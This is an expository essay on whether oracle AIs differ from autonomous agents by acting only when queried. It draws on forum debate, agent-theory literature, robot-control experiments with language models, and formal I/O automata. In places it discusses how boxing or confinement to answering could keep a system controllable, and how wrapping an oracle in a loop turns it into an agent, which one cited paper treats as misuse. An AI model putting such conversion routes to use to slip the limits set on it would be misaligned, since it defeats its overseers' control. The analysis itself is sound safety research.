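# Oracle AI and autonomous agents: is the difference whether a system uses its outputs only when asked?

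## What an oracle is, what an agent is, and why the difference is unclear

An oracle AI is a system that affects the world only by answering questions. An autonomous agent acts without a person asking for each step. The contrast comes up mostly in AI safety, where people have long argued over whether a very capable system would be easier to control if it only answered questions. That argument depends on a clear distinction between the two kinds of system, which is hard to make.

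In September 2020, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, wrote that the difference between an oracle and an agent had seemed obvious to him until he found that he could not say what it was. A system that can answer any question can also answer "what should the steering wheel do next?", so an oracle plus some robotics could drive a car, and he did not think the robotics could be what made it an agent. He proposed that an oracle uses its output channels only when somebody probes it, while an autonomous agent uses them unprompted.

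The commenter was very probably Rafael Harth, an independent researcher. A follow-up directly under the comment carries his name and develops the same framing. The 2020 comment also compares iterated amplification and debate, two proposals for building capable AI that people can still supervise, and Harth's profile on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, lists a guide to both. The commenter had come to the question through corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, which he suspected was a weaker requirement for an oracle than for an autonomous agent.

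### A route planner and a self-driving car

A phone's route planner is an everyday program that resembles an oracle. The user types a start and a destination and taps a button. The program stores the map as a network of junctions and road segments, with an estimated travel time for each segment. It searches the network for the path with the shortest total time and draws it on the screen.

An input channel is any way information reaches a system. The planner's input channels are the text fields, the phone's satellite positioning and a feed of traffic reports. An output channel is any way a system affects what lies outside it, and the planner's main one is the screen. The tap on the button is a query (or probe), which is an input that serves as a request for an output and on which that output depends. The user gets a different route if the destination changes, and no route appears without a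 tap.

A self-driving car plans routes too, but its output channels include the steering, the accelerator and the brakes, and its input channels include cameras. To drive, its software needs a policy π, which is a rule that gives an action a = π(s) for each situation s. A policy does nothing by itself, so the car also needs a control loop. This is a program that, many times a second, reads the sensors, works out the current situation, gets an action from the policy and sends it to the motors. Each action affects what the loop reads next. Steering left, for example, changes which part of the road is in front of the cameras.

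Researchers usually write this down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation given the current situation and the action, and a reward that scores the results. According to the 2020 comment, an oracle could answer the question "what's the next move in this MDP".

The planner and the car may share much of their code, including the search that finds the route. A person reads the planner's route and steers, while the car's control loop passes the route on without anyone having to read it.

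### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The usual definition of an oracle, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", comes from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). By this definition, answering is itself a way of acting, though a narrow one. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Oracle AI*, which credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, adds that an oracle with goals is not causally isolated from the world, because it has at least one channel for questions and one for answers.

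The definition doesn't specify what limits an oracle to answering questions. Its builders might box it, meaning they give it no connection to anything except a text channel. Or they might give it other channels and rely on its being motivated not to use them. People use both ideas of an oracle and confuse them. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that writers often assume oracles are boxed and sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles.

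Bostrom set the oracle beside three other types, which he called castes, in the tenth chapter of *Superintelligence*, his book of 2014. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, summarised most of the scheme for an online reading group:

- An oracle answers questions and does nothing else. A simple one might take only yes-or-no questions, and a more ambitious one would take open-ended questions and rank the possible answers.
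- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign pursues broad, possibly very long-range objectives in the world without waiting for commands.
- A tool is a system that its designers did not build to show goal-directed behaviour.

Grace pointed out that "sovereign" covers even an AI that works in an office and has no ambition to control the world, and that any human would count as one too if humans were artificial. Bostrom thought the four types would eventually have similar abilities, since each could more or less emulate the others. He separated them because they call for different ways of keeping control. He also thought that genies and sovereigns were not sharply different. A genie told to "run this company well", for instance, may work for years before its next command.

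"Tool" has a second meaning that is at least as common. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and leaves the user to decide what to do. A tool AI in this sense gives people information but does not act on it. Bostrom's definition depends on how the designers meant the system to behave, while Karnofsky's depends on who acts, so a system could meet either one without the other. The 2020 commenter admitted that he could not say, without looking it up, whether "tool AI" covered every system without goals or only those that also wait for a query. He settled on the narrower reading.

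People classify even a route planner in different ways. One member of Grace's reading group tried sorting existing software into Bostrom's types. He or she listed pocket calculators (Bostrom's own example) and Google's search engine as oracles, automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns, and satellite-navigation driving assistants and industrial robots as genies. A week later, in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16*, Grace's post on tool AI, members of the same group treated Google Maps as a standard case of a tool. But somebody who types in two addresses is surely asking a question, which would make the program an oracle. Writers also disagree about how the types relate to each other. Arbital classifies oracles as a subtype of genie, presumably because answering a question is one kind of command, whereas Grace thought an oracle could be a kind of tool or a tightly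 constrained kind of genie, depending on whether it had goals.

Voice assistants make the difference even less clear. In an online exchange, *What does it take for something to qualify as agent AI?*, one participant asked whether an oracle like Siri, Apple's assistant, would become an agent if a user could tell it to phone for an ambulance as well as ask it for the weather. The reply was that it definitely would, and that a proper oracle would probably have no internet connection at all. But this assistant acts only when somebody speaks to it, and Bostrom would presumably have called it a genie. Under the 2020 proposal, it is no more autonomous when it phones for an ambulance than when it reads out the forecast, provided it does each on request.

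Oracle AI has little to do with the "oracle" of computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. In that field, an oracle is an imaginary black box that correctly answers every instance of some fixed problem in a single step, even where no program could. Mathematicians use it to study what else would become computable if, for example, one could always find out whether a given program will eventually stop. It is used in proofs, and nobody proposes to build one. A reader of Arbital's entry complained, fairly, that borrowing the word could cause confusion.

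### Two meanings of "agent"

"Agent" is a more confusing term than "oracle" because people use it in two senses and often switch between them. The broad sense comes from the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which counts something as an agent if one can regard it as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators, such as motors or a screen. Russell and Norvig grant that even a pocket calculator can be viewed this way, since it perceives "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying "4", but they add that doing so does little to help anyone understand calculators.

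The calculator is also Bostrom's example of an existing oracle, one that is superhuman within its narrow field. So in the broad sense of "agent", every oracle is an agent, because the questions it receives count as perceptions and the answers it gives count as actions.

When people contrast agents with other systems, by "agents" they usually mean goal-directed systems, which select outputs for their expected effect on some outcome. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* illustrated this with an imagined later version of Google Maps. An ordinary planner finds the quickest route through the network as it stands. The imagined one gives different drivers different recommendations to keep traffic jams down across the whole city, and it improves by learning from where the drivers then go. It chooses what to show each driver based on the effect that showing it will have. Drivers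 enter the same two addresses and see the same kind of map as before, so they can't tell from the screen that the answer now has a purpose beyond their own trip.

A weakness of the narrow sense, raised in the same discussion, is that with a little ingenuity one can describe anything as having a goal. One could say that Google Maps has the sole goal of arranging the pixels on a screen into the shortest route, and something similar of a nuclear explosion. A term this broad doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. Another participant replied that the worry about agents was about adaptive planning, where a system finds new means to its end as circumstances change, rather than about goals in this broad sense. A bomb doesn't plan in that way. This reply seems right, and the definition above tends to support it, since "selected for their expected effect" requires a process inside the system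 that does the selecting. A system's behaviour therefore doesn't always show whether it is goal-directed, and somebody may have to examine how it arrives at its outputs.

Neither sense of "agent" depends on whether the system waits for a request. A calculator is an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense even though it waits for a key press, and the imagined traffic planner pursues its goal only through answers drivers request.

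### How a language model comes to act

Large language models have made the question practical, because the same model can run in a chat window or in a program that acts. The model itself maps text to probabilities. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). A short program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. In a chat window, a person reads the resulting text. To make the same model act, developers add another program, called scaffolding. It adds to the model's input a list of available tools (a web search, a file editor, a mail account) and the format for requesting one. When the model's output contains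 a request in that format, the scaffolding carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until an output contains no request. This is the car's control loop with text in place of camera images. The text so far is the situation, the model is the policy, and the request is the action.

Ediz Ucar, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, proposed a thought experiment in which someone gives a perfect oracle, with nothing agent-like about it, some simple scaffolding with access to the programming interfaces of other software. The combined system could be highly agentic. Such scaffolding is now common, and coding assistants rely on it to edit files and run tests. Whether a system is an oracle or an agent can therefore depend on where one draws its boundary. The model alone returns text for text, like an oracle, but with its scaffolding it can take actions such as sending an email.

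### Body, goals or initiative

One possible difference between an oracle and an autonomous agent is that the agent has a body, meaning motors and wheels or at least some output channel beyond answers on a screen. Steven Byrnes (2019) drew roughly this contrast in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, where an oracle only gives answers, whereas an agent may also send emails or control actuators. (He later marked the post as old and containing errors, and its title treats "oracle" and "tool" as roughly the same thing.) Another possible difference is goals, which would mean that what matters is whether a system selects its outputs for their effects, whatever channels it has.

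The remaining candidate is initiative, meaning whether a system produces outputs when nobody has asked for any. The 2020 comment presented this as a distinction its author never heard people make, but it was already some years old. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 16*, one participant described a tool as something that always waits and "defaults to doing nothing", and an agent as something that starts pursuing goals as soon as it boots up. Another participant objected that pressing the start button on a tool is much the same as booting an agent, so physically the distinction mostly vanishes once the tool is running.

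## Why a robot body does not make the difference

The body is the easiest of the three candidates to rule out. Behind the steering-wheel example in the 2020 comment is a general recipe for turning an oracle into something that behaves like an agent, and the recipe leaves the oracle itself alone. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An oracle can answer arbitrary questions.
2. "What is the next move?" is a question.
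3. A simple device can carry out each answer.
4. Therefore an oracle plus a device behaves like an agent, although the oracle is the same as before.

The second premise of this conversion argument is hard to dispute, at least once someone has stated the move's purpose. The other two premises are claims about what oracles and machines can do, and researchers have recently tested something close to both on robots.

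### A corridor with three squares

In the usual notation for a Markov decision process, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the current situation and the action.

A small example is a corridor of three squares, numbered 1, 2 and 3. A cart starts on square 1, and the task ends when it reaches square 3. The actions are "left" and "right". Each moves the cart one square, except that "left" from square 1 runs it into the wall, so it stays on square 1. The reward for every step is R(s, a) = −1.

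To find the best next move, an oracle has to count the cost of the step itself and of everything that comes after it. The value of a move is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations and V(s′) is the value of the best move from s′. Since the task ends on square 3, V(3) = 0, and one can work backwards from there. From square 2, "right" costs 1 and finishes the task, so it is worth −1. "Left" costs 1 and puts the cart two steps away from the goal, so it is worth −3. From square 1, "right" costs 1 and leads to square 2, for a total of −2, while "left" wastes a step and leaves two still to go, for a total of −3.

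| Cart is on | Value of "right" | Value of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Square 2 | −1 | −3 |

Now suppose a short program reads the cart's position, queries the oracle and passes the answer to a motor. For square 1 the oracle answers "right", and the motor moves the cart to square 2. The program queries the oracle again, the answer is again "right", and the motor moves the cart to the goal. If the two answers appeared on a screen instead, the cart would not move, but the oracle would have done the same arithmetic and produced the same answers.

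### Agents without bodies, and a body that only answers

One could take the corridor example to show the opposite of what the 2020 commenter intended. The motor distinguishes the cart that moves from the cart that doesn't, so perhaps having a body does make the difference.

But the device in the example has two parts, a motor and a loop that keeps submitting questions, and we can change each separately. If we replace the cart with a number in a computer's memory, and the motor with a line of code that adds or subtracts 1, the loop takes the number from 1 to 3 in two steps, just as it did with the cart, but without a body. If we keep the motor and remove the loop, the cart rolls to square 2 when somebody types in a question and stays there until somebody types in another.

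Plenty of real software acts without a body. An automated trading program buys and sells without moving anything, and a coding assistant edits files. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model and "given a goal and the tools to pursue it", in contrast to a "query-answering chatbot". A body isn't part of the definition. Its example is Co-Scientist, a research system. In 2024 a scientist named Penadés asked it how some superbugs jump between host species, which his laboratory had already worked out but not published. Within two days he had five ranked explanations, and the top one was his own team's hypothesis. This case makes it hard to draw a clean line between oracles and agents. Penadés got an answer to a question, but Google DeepMind calls the system an agent because it planned and used tools to produce that answer.

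The body criterion also fails because a system can have a robot body without being an agent. An oracle with no screen might write its answers on paper with a robot arm that moves only to answer questions people have asked. By the usual definition this is still an oracle, and the arm makes it no more of an agent than a printer would. If the arm could also reach a light switch, there would be more reason to worry, because the system could then control the light as well as write answers.

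Byrnes's version of the criterion, on which an agent has some output channel beyond answers, works better than requiring a literal body because it covers emails as well as motors. Its weakness is that the same output, such as the word "right", can be an answer when shown on a screen or a command when sent to a motor. Robot experiments show how little the two differ from the model's side. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test in which language models steer a small wheeled robot around a building, the available commands include driving a distance, rotating, taking a photograph and sending a person a Slack message. The model outputs each command as a short piece of text, and separate software turns some of them into wheel movements and others into chat messages.

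### Language models that control robots

Engineers have been turning the outputs of language models into robot actions for several years. In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model picked each next step from a list of skills that the robot had already learned. Engineers later trained the model itself on recordings of robot movements. A survey, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), describes these vision-language-action models, such as the early RT-2, as models for images and text that developers adapt to produce robot actions. The model in *VLA-0* (2025) outputs actions as numbers in ordinary text.

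However, systems of this kind are weak evidence for the conversion argument, because one can fairly object that a model retrained to produce motor commands is no longer the same oracle. A better test uses a general model with no robot training.

*Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports such a test with Gemini 2.0, a general model for text and images, and a two-armed robot. The model received a description of the task and of the commands for moving the grippers, followed by pictures of the scene. It then wrote code, which the surrounding software ran on the robot before returning new pictures and a report of what had happened. On seven simulated tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, the faster version of Gemini 2.0 succeeded 27% of the time, and a version with extra training in spatial reasoning 53%. On a real robot, the version with extra training succeeded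 25% of the time over three tasks and never folded a dress successfully. With ten demonstrations in its input, its success rate rose to 65%.

By 2026 the results were much better, and the set-up had become simpler. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, studied GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 12 sets of robot tasks. They write the arrangement as

aₜ ~ π(· | G, Oₜ, hₜ),

where G is the instruction, Oₜ is the current set of camera images, hₜ is the history so far and aₜ is the model's output. That output is text containing numbers, for example a target position for the gripper. This is the second premise of the conversion argument in mathematical notation: everything to the right of the bar is the question, and aₜ is the answer.

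Du and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to grade movements. They gave it the instruction, a statement of what each movement was meant to achieve, and pictures from before and after, and it labelled the movement a success or a failure and gave a reason. The same model therefore worked both as a robot's policy and as a grader whose outputs went into a dataset and did not move anything, which is a clear example of the argument's conclusion.

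In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) varied the software around GPT-6 Astra one part at a time to see what helped. They call this software a harness, and it serves as scaffolding for a robot. Their final design succeeded on 83.3% of the simulated RoboLab-120 suite, against 57.1% for the best earlier system, and in 15 of 20 trials on real robots. They concluded that the model's success depends more on judging where things are than on working out the movements. When they asked for the robot's joint angles instead of a gripper position, the model usually wrote a small program to calculate the angles, and it produced them directly only about 30% of the time. Much of the model's contribution therefore seems to be answering questions such as "where is the cup?", which anybody could also ask an oracle.

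The first premise is still an idealisation, because current models answer many questions of the form "what is the next move?" badly. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), a general model without robot training succeeded on 73.2% of short tasks, but on only 27.3% of long ones and 11.3% of those that needed precise contact. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar split for a model that controlled a two-armed robot through 11 low-level commands. The model coped with new layouts and open-ended instructions but was poor at contact, although this was an exploratory study with one model and one scene per configuration. In Du and colleagues' data, the model went for the wrong object, category or order in only 0.2% of failed movements, and grasping was the main difficulty. These weaknesses limit how good an agent one can make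 from current models, but a robot that picks its own next move is still an agent even if it moves clumsily.

*LLM robots can't pass butter* describes a comparison in *Butter-Bench* between models and people steering the same robot. The people sat at a computer and used the same commands as the models, and they generally did better. Somebody watching the robot could not have told from its body whether a model or a person was choosing the moves.

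### Where the goal comes from

The question "What is the next move?" has no answer until someone specifies the goal. In the corridor, the step cost and the end point define the goal. If the task ended on square 1 instead, the right answer from square 2 would be "left", and the oracle would produce it equally well. In Du and colleagues' formula, the instruction G is part of the input at every turn. A critic of the conversion argument can therefore say that the oracle supplies only skill and a person supplies the goal, so the apparent new agent is really a person with a very good tool.

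The goal does come from the person, but that doesn't show that a body makes the difference, since the goal isn't in the motor either. The source of the goal also matters less than one might expect, because the person has to state the goal only once. The loop then copies it into every later question, so the person doesn't need to stay involved.

The people who most want to build AI without goals accept this point. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities but would not pursue goals. Their forum summary of the paper describes how a bad actor could turn such a system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and repeatedly feeding it the observations that follow from each action. These are the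 same steps as in the corridor, and Bengio's team lists them as a form of misuse that needs technical and legal safeguards.

A question can also contain a goal that nobody has stated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio's team, contrasts a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that only learns to fit its observations. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion replied that they could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. Labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would then be enough to make it a chess player. "Quality" already implies the goal, since a chess move is good only if it helps to win. Anybody who always plays the top-rated move therefore has a chess player without having told the classifier to win.

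### Speed and feedback

A more practical objection is that correct answers aren't enough to control a machine. Each answer also has to arrive in time and take account of what happened after the previous one.

The corridor can show what feedback adds. Suppose that the cart's wheels slip one time in five, so that it sometimes stays where it is. An oracle that answers once, with the plan "right, right", gets the cart to square 3 only if neither step slips, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the program reads the position after every step and asks again, the cart always gets there in the end, after 2.5 steps on average. The oracle is no cleverer in the second case. The improvement comes from the program, which tells it where the cart is. (Whether a sensor reading that arrives with no person behind it should count as a query is a problem of its own.)

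Real robots often fail at individual movements. Du and colleagues found that 49.8% of GPT-6 Astra's successful episodes included at least one failed movement, and that the model recovered from 57.7% of all failed movements before the episode ended. It could hardly have done so without new pictures. But feedback isn't needed at every moment. Wu and colleagues got better and faster results when they let the model send a few movements at once, such as approaching an object, grasping it and pulling back, with no pictures in between. The model used this option in about 30% of cases. So a system that only answers questions can get feedback through the questions it is asked, and it can do without feedback for short stretches.

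Speed is a harder problem, because large models often take seconds to respond. A car at 100 km/h covers about 83 metres in three seconds, so an oracle that needs three seconds to answer "what should the steering wheel do next?" can't drive on a motorway, however good its answers are. The robots in most of these experiments work at a table, where the objects stay still. Wu and colleagues tried to save time by having the model work out its next movements while the robot was still carrying out the last ones. Success fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, a difference of only four runs out of 60, but the total time also went up, and they went back to letting the robot stand still while the model worked. They found that the model had trouble predicting where the robot would be by the time its answer took effect.

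The Gemini Robotics Team solved the problem for its own robots by changing the components. It made a smaller model that responds in under 160 milliseconds instead of seconds, and added a second program on the robot that turns the model's output into movements. The whole chain, from camera image to movement commands, takes about 250 milliseconds. Since each output contains several movements, the robot gets 50 commands a second. But the team also trained this system on thousands of hours of recordings of people operating the robots. The third premise therefore needs weakening for fast tasks, because the device is no longer simple, nor is the model still a general oracle that somebody merely plugged in.

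Still, the objection distinguishes fast agents from slow ones, not agents from oracles. Someone who plays chess by post may take days over a move but is just as much an agent.

### Does the oracle act, or the combination?

The conclusion of the conversion argument applies to an oracle plus a device, not to the oracle alone. This seems to be the best reply to anyone who takes the argument to show that oracles are secretly agents. But it leaves open how much someone gains by building an oracle if adding only a loop and a motor turns it into an agent.

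Commenters argued about this under Bengio's proposal. One took the extreme position that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another answered that what counts is how people trained the model, not how they use it. In a further reply, someone suggested that this might be a "Chinese room" situation. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of that name, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. One well-known response is that the understanding belongs to the room as a whole. The commenter proposed that, likewise, "the model + the way it is used" might be an agent even if neither part is one alone. The corridor fits this description well. The oracle compares numbers, the program passes messages back and forth, and the motor turns, but only the three together get a cart to square 3.

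A defender of oracles gave a reason why the extreme position must be wrong. A dangerous agent selects its outputs to bring about some outcome, even when people try to prevent it. If people change how they respond, the agent has to change its outputs. An oracle's outputs depend on something like truth, which stays the same whatever people do with the answer. (The commenter set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where giving an answer helps to make it true.)

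We can test this claim by tampering with the cart. Suppose somebody swaps two wires, so that "right" sends the cart left. The program asks the oracle for the best move from square 1 in the corridor as the table describes it. The correct answer is still "right", so the cart runs into the wall, and it will do so again for as long as the program keeps asking. A system that selected its outputs to get the cart to square 3, and that knew about the wires, would answer "left". The oracle would answer "left" only if the question mentioned the fault. The two components therefore differ, but the difference can't be seen while the wiring is correct.

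A commenter in the same discussion worried about how people would use an oracle's answers. If some random process connects the answers to the world, the commenter wrote, things are probably fine. In the corridor, a motor that ignores the answers and moves by coin toss would need six steps on average, and the oracle would not influence where the cart went. But people don't use answers at random. They ask what code to put into a robot and then install it, often with commercial reasons to automate that step. The commenter asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world towards particular outcomes when people use it this way.

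For the corridor, the answer is clearly yes. With the wires in order, true answers bring the cart to square 3 from wherever it starts. The robot-code version, in which the oracle is asked for a program that gets the cart to the goal, is even clearer. The oracle can return one line, "always go right". Once somebody copies that line into the cart, the cart will reach square 3 even if the oracle is switched off. Any agency at that point can't be in the oracle, although it came from there.

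The defender and one participant who replied both accepted that a loop with feedback could turn an oracle into a dangerous agent. The defender thought an oracle that only outputs a plan was much less worrying, which the other participant found plausible but not certain. Elsewhere in the discussion, somebody warned that people can accidentally turn an oracle into an agent by creating any consistent route from its answers to the world, even without feedback, and the one-line program is such a route.

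The number of requests also depends on what we count as the system. When the program steers the cart one step at a time, it queries the oracle twice, once for each move. But if the system includes the program and motor as well as the oracle, it receives only one request, the press of a start button, and then makes both moves without being asked again.

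## The proposed criterion: outputs only when asked, or also unasked

Harth proposes that an oracle uses its output channels only when somebody probes it. As it stands, this criterion is too imprecise to apply to a case like the cart in the corridor. To tell whether the cart ever moved unasked, we need to know what counts as a request, when a request ends and whose outputs to watch.

By 1988, computer scientists had most of the concepts needed to state the criterion precisely. *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata* (Lynch and Tuttle, 1988) describes a model for programs that run side by side and exchange signals, such as the parts of a computer network. The model strictly separates the actions a system controls from those its surroundings control, and the criterion depends on the same separation.

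### An exact version

In Lynch and Tuttle's model, a system has a set of states, including one or more start states, and a fixed list of actions of three kinds. The surroundings perform the input actions, such as pressing a key. The system performs the output actions, which its surroundings can observe, and the internal actions, which they can't. A step is a triple (s, a, s′), which means that action a can take the system from state s to state s′. A state is reachable if some finite series of steps leads to it from a start state.

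The running example is a candy machine with two buttons, whose state is a single variable that starts at 0. Pressing button 1 sets the variable to 1, and the machine can then dispense a Skybar. Pressing button 2 sets it to 2, and the machine can then dispense a Heath bar or an Almond Joy, but not both. Dispensing a bar resets the variable to 0, and no bar can come out at 0.

A system in this model can restrict when its outputs and internal actions happen, but it can't block an input. Lynch and Tuttle write that it "generates output and internal actions autonomously". They mean that the system's own rules control the action, which is weaker than Harth's similar-sounding claim. In their sense, the candy machine dispenses a bar autonomously even when a customer has just pressed the button for it.

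Harth's criterion therefore needs one addition, which is a way to tell whether a query is pending. Suppose we mark some of the input actions as queries. Let q(s) = 1 if, in state s, a query has arrived and the system hasn't finished responding to it, and let q(s) = 0 otherwise. (If the system's state doesn't already record this, we can add a note of it to our description without changing how the system behaves.) Then:

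- A system is non-autonomous if q(s) = 1 in every reachable state s in which an output can happen.
- A system is autonomous if an output can happen in at least one reachable state s with q(s) = 0.

Every system is one or the other. The candy machine is non-autonomous, because the variable is 0 whenever nobody is waiting for a bar.

Both definitions depend on what a system can do, so an assistant that could send its user an unrequested message is autonomous even if it has never sent one. A machine that can never produce output is trivially non-autonomous. Lynch and Tuttle give the example of a candy machine that accepts every button push but never dispenses candy. Such a machine would be useless as an oracle, because an oracle also has to answer.

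The definitions also depend on which outputs are counted. A calculator gets slightly warm when it runs, and many calculators blank the display after a few minutes to save the battery. Read literally, the definition of an output channel covers both, so it would make an ordinary calculator autonomous. The sensible remedy is to list the outputs that matter before applying the criterion.

Finally, the criterion needs a rule for when a query ends. For the candy machine, the query ends when the machine dispenses the bar. For a chatbot, it could end at the token that marks the end of the reply. Without such a rule, one could describe any system as still working on the first request it ever received, which makes tasks that run for months a hard case.

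### Withholding every input

The exact version leads to a simple experiment, the no-input test. One lets the system finish all its answers, then blocks every input and waits. A query is a kind of input, so any output that still appears is unasked, and a system that produces one is autonomous.

A calculator produces nothing under these conditions, apart from blanking its display. A plain chatbot doesn't either, because the surrounding program runs the language model only when a message arrives. A digital alarm clock does produce outputs, since its display changes from 6:59 to 7:00 without anyone touching it. It is harder to say whether its ringing at seven is also unasked, because somebody set the alarm the night before.

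The thermostat is more awkward. If one disconnects its temperature sensor, a simple thermostat leaves the heating as it is, so it looks like the calculator. But with the sensor connected, it turns the heating on when the room gets cold, and nobody has to ask. The same goes for a trading program that buys a share whenever the price falls below 90. Cut off its price feed and it does nothing, although in normal use it may spend its owner's money all night. (A cruder program that buys 100 shares every hour at any price would go on buying.)

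A second experiment detects these cases. Instead of blocking every input, one withholds only the queries and lets everything else through.

| System | Every input withheld | Only queries withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No output | No output |
| Digital alarm clock | Display keeps changing | Display keeps changing |
| Thermostat | No output | Switches the heating |
| Plain chatbot | No output | No output |
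| Trading program with a price limit | No output | Buys shares |

The entries for the thermostat and the trading program assume that a temperature or a price isn't a query. That seems right, since a price isn't a request for anything, but it is a judgement, and it can be difficult to make for sensor feeds. The main advantage of the no-input test is that it doesn't require this judgement, but if a system produces no output during the test, that proves little.

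Silence proves little for other reasons too. The observer may not have waited long enough. Lynch and Tuttle consider only "fair" runs, in which every component keeps getting its turn, so a component can't sit idle forever while one of its outputs remains possible. But their runs are sequences of steps without times attached, so the output could still come a year later. The observer may also have started from the wrong state. For example, a candy machine might drop a free bar some time after every tenth sale. A new machine stays silent if nobody touches it, because the unasked output is possible only after ten sales, and those need inputs.

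Non-autonomy is what Lynch and Tuttle call a safety property, a condition that must hold at every point of a run. (The term isn't specific to AI safety.) A single unasked output is enough to show that a system lacks this property, though no finite run can prove that the system has it. Lynch and Tuttle contrast safety properties with liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, such as a bar of the right kind after each push.

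Confirming a safety property requires examining the system's rules, and Lynch and Tuttle do this for the candy machine by induction. They show that the variable is 1 exactly when the most recent event was a push of button 1, 2 exactly when it was a push of button 2, and 0 otherwise. This is true at the start, and each of the five actions keeps it true. A bar can therefore come out only immediately after a push.

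The same kind of proof could work for a chatbot, even though nobody can follow what a large language model computes, because the proof would be about the short program that runs the model. If that program runs the model only after a message arrives, and does nothing with the resulting text except display it, then the chatbot is non-autonomous whatever the model's parameters are. Someone would still have to check that the program has no bugs and that the model's text can't make it do anything else, but this is much easier than understanding the model.

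### Programs that start by themselves

Software engineers reached a similar distinction by asking what makes a piece of code run. Parunak (1997), in *Go to the Ant*, described the history of programming as a series of steps towards more self-contained units of software. A subroutine runs when another part of the program calls it. An object, which bundles code with the data it works on, originally ran only when something sent it a message. An agent runs according to its own rules and goals. Parunak noted that people sometimes say "autonomous agent" to emphasise that it needs no external invocation, which is close to how Harth used "autonomous" 23 years later.

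Parunak's models came from insects. A simulated foraging ant follows five rules, one of which makes it wander in a random direction when it senses no scent trail. It would keep walking without any scents, food or obstacles, so it counts as autonomous under the no-input test, even though none of its five rules involves planning.

James Odell explained the idea to working programmers in ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001). One of his examples is a set of paint booths at General Motors. Each unpainted car or truck coming down the line is posted as a job where every booth's software can read it. When a booth has nearly finished its current job, its software looks through the posted jobs and bids for one, without a central program telling it when to bid. It bids more if the booth is already spraying the right colour.

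Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, came closest to Harth with pro-activeness, which they listed as one of four properties of agents, along with autonomy, social ability and reactivity. Pro-active systems show goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative" rather than only responding to their environment. Wooldridge and Jennings used "autonomy" more broadly, to mean that a system operates without direct intervention by people or others and has some control over its own actions and internal state. Harth's "autonomous" therefore matches part of their "pro-active" better than it matches their "autonomous". Their definition of pro-activeness also ties initiative to having goals, which Harth considered a separate matter.

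To illustrate initiative, Wooldridge and Jennings imagined a digital assistant of the future. When an email arrives saying that a conference has accepted the user's paper, the assistant starts to look into travel arrangements "without prompting". The user didn't ask it to, so the assistant is autonomous under Harth's criterion. But the email triggered the search, and with every input blocked, the assistant would never have looked up flights. It is in the same position as the thermostat. The example suggests that people usually call an action "unprompted" when nobody asked for it, even if some event triggered it.

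*COMP310 Chapter 2* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013), a set of lecture slides for a later university course, seems to require more. The slides describe pro-activeness as generating goals and trying to achieve them, and as "not driven solely by events". An assistant with a fixed rule that any acceptance email triggers a flight search might not meet this standard, because the slides treat stimulus-response rules as mere reaction, which is the easy case. The assistant would still be autonomous in Harth's sense, because his criterion doesn't distinguish a fixed rule from a flexible plan as long as the output comes without a query.

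The same course also discusses MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood diseases and looks very much like an oracle. Wooldridge and colleagues deny that it was an agent, because it learned about the world only by asking its user questions and because it didn't operate on patients. Both reasons concern which channels MYCIN had, rather than when it used them. Harth would presumably also deny that it was an agent, but because it worked only when a doctor consulted it. The doctor hadn't individually requested MYCIN's questions, but it asked them while the doctor's own query was still pending.

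Other definitions from the 1990s disagree about whether an agent has to act unasked. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser collected several in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* Barbara Hayes-Roth's definition requires agents to perceive, reason and act continuously, which excludes anything that sits idle between requests. IBM's describes software that carries out operations for a user or another program with some independence, using some knowledge of the user's goals or desires. A program that acts only on request could meet IBM's definition if it knew something about what the user wanted and worked out for itself how to achieve it.

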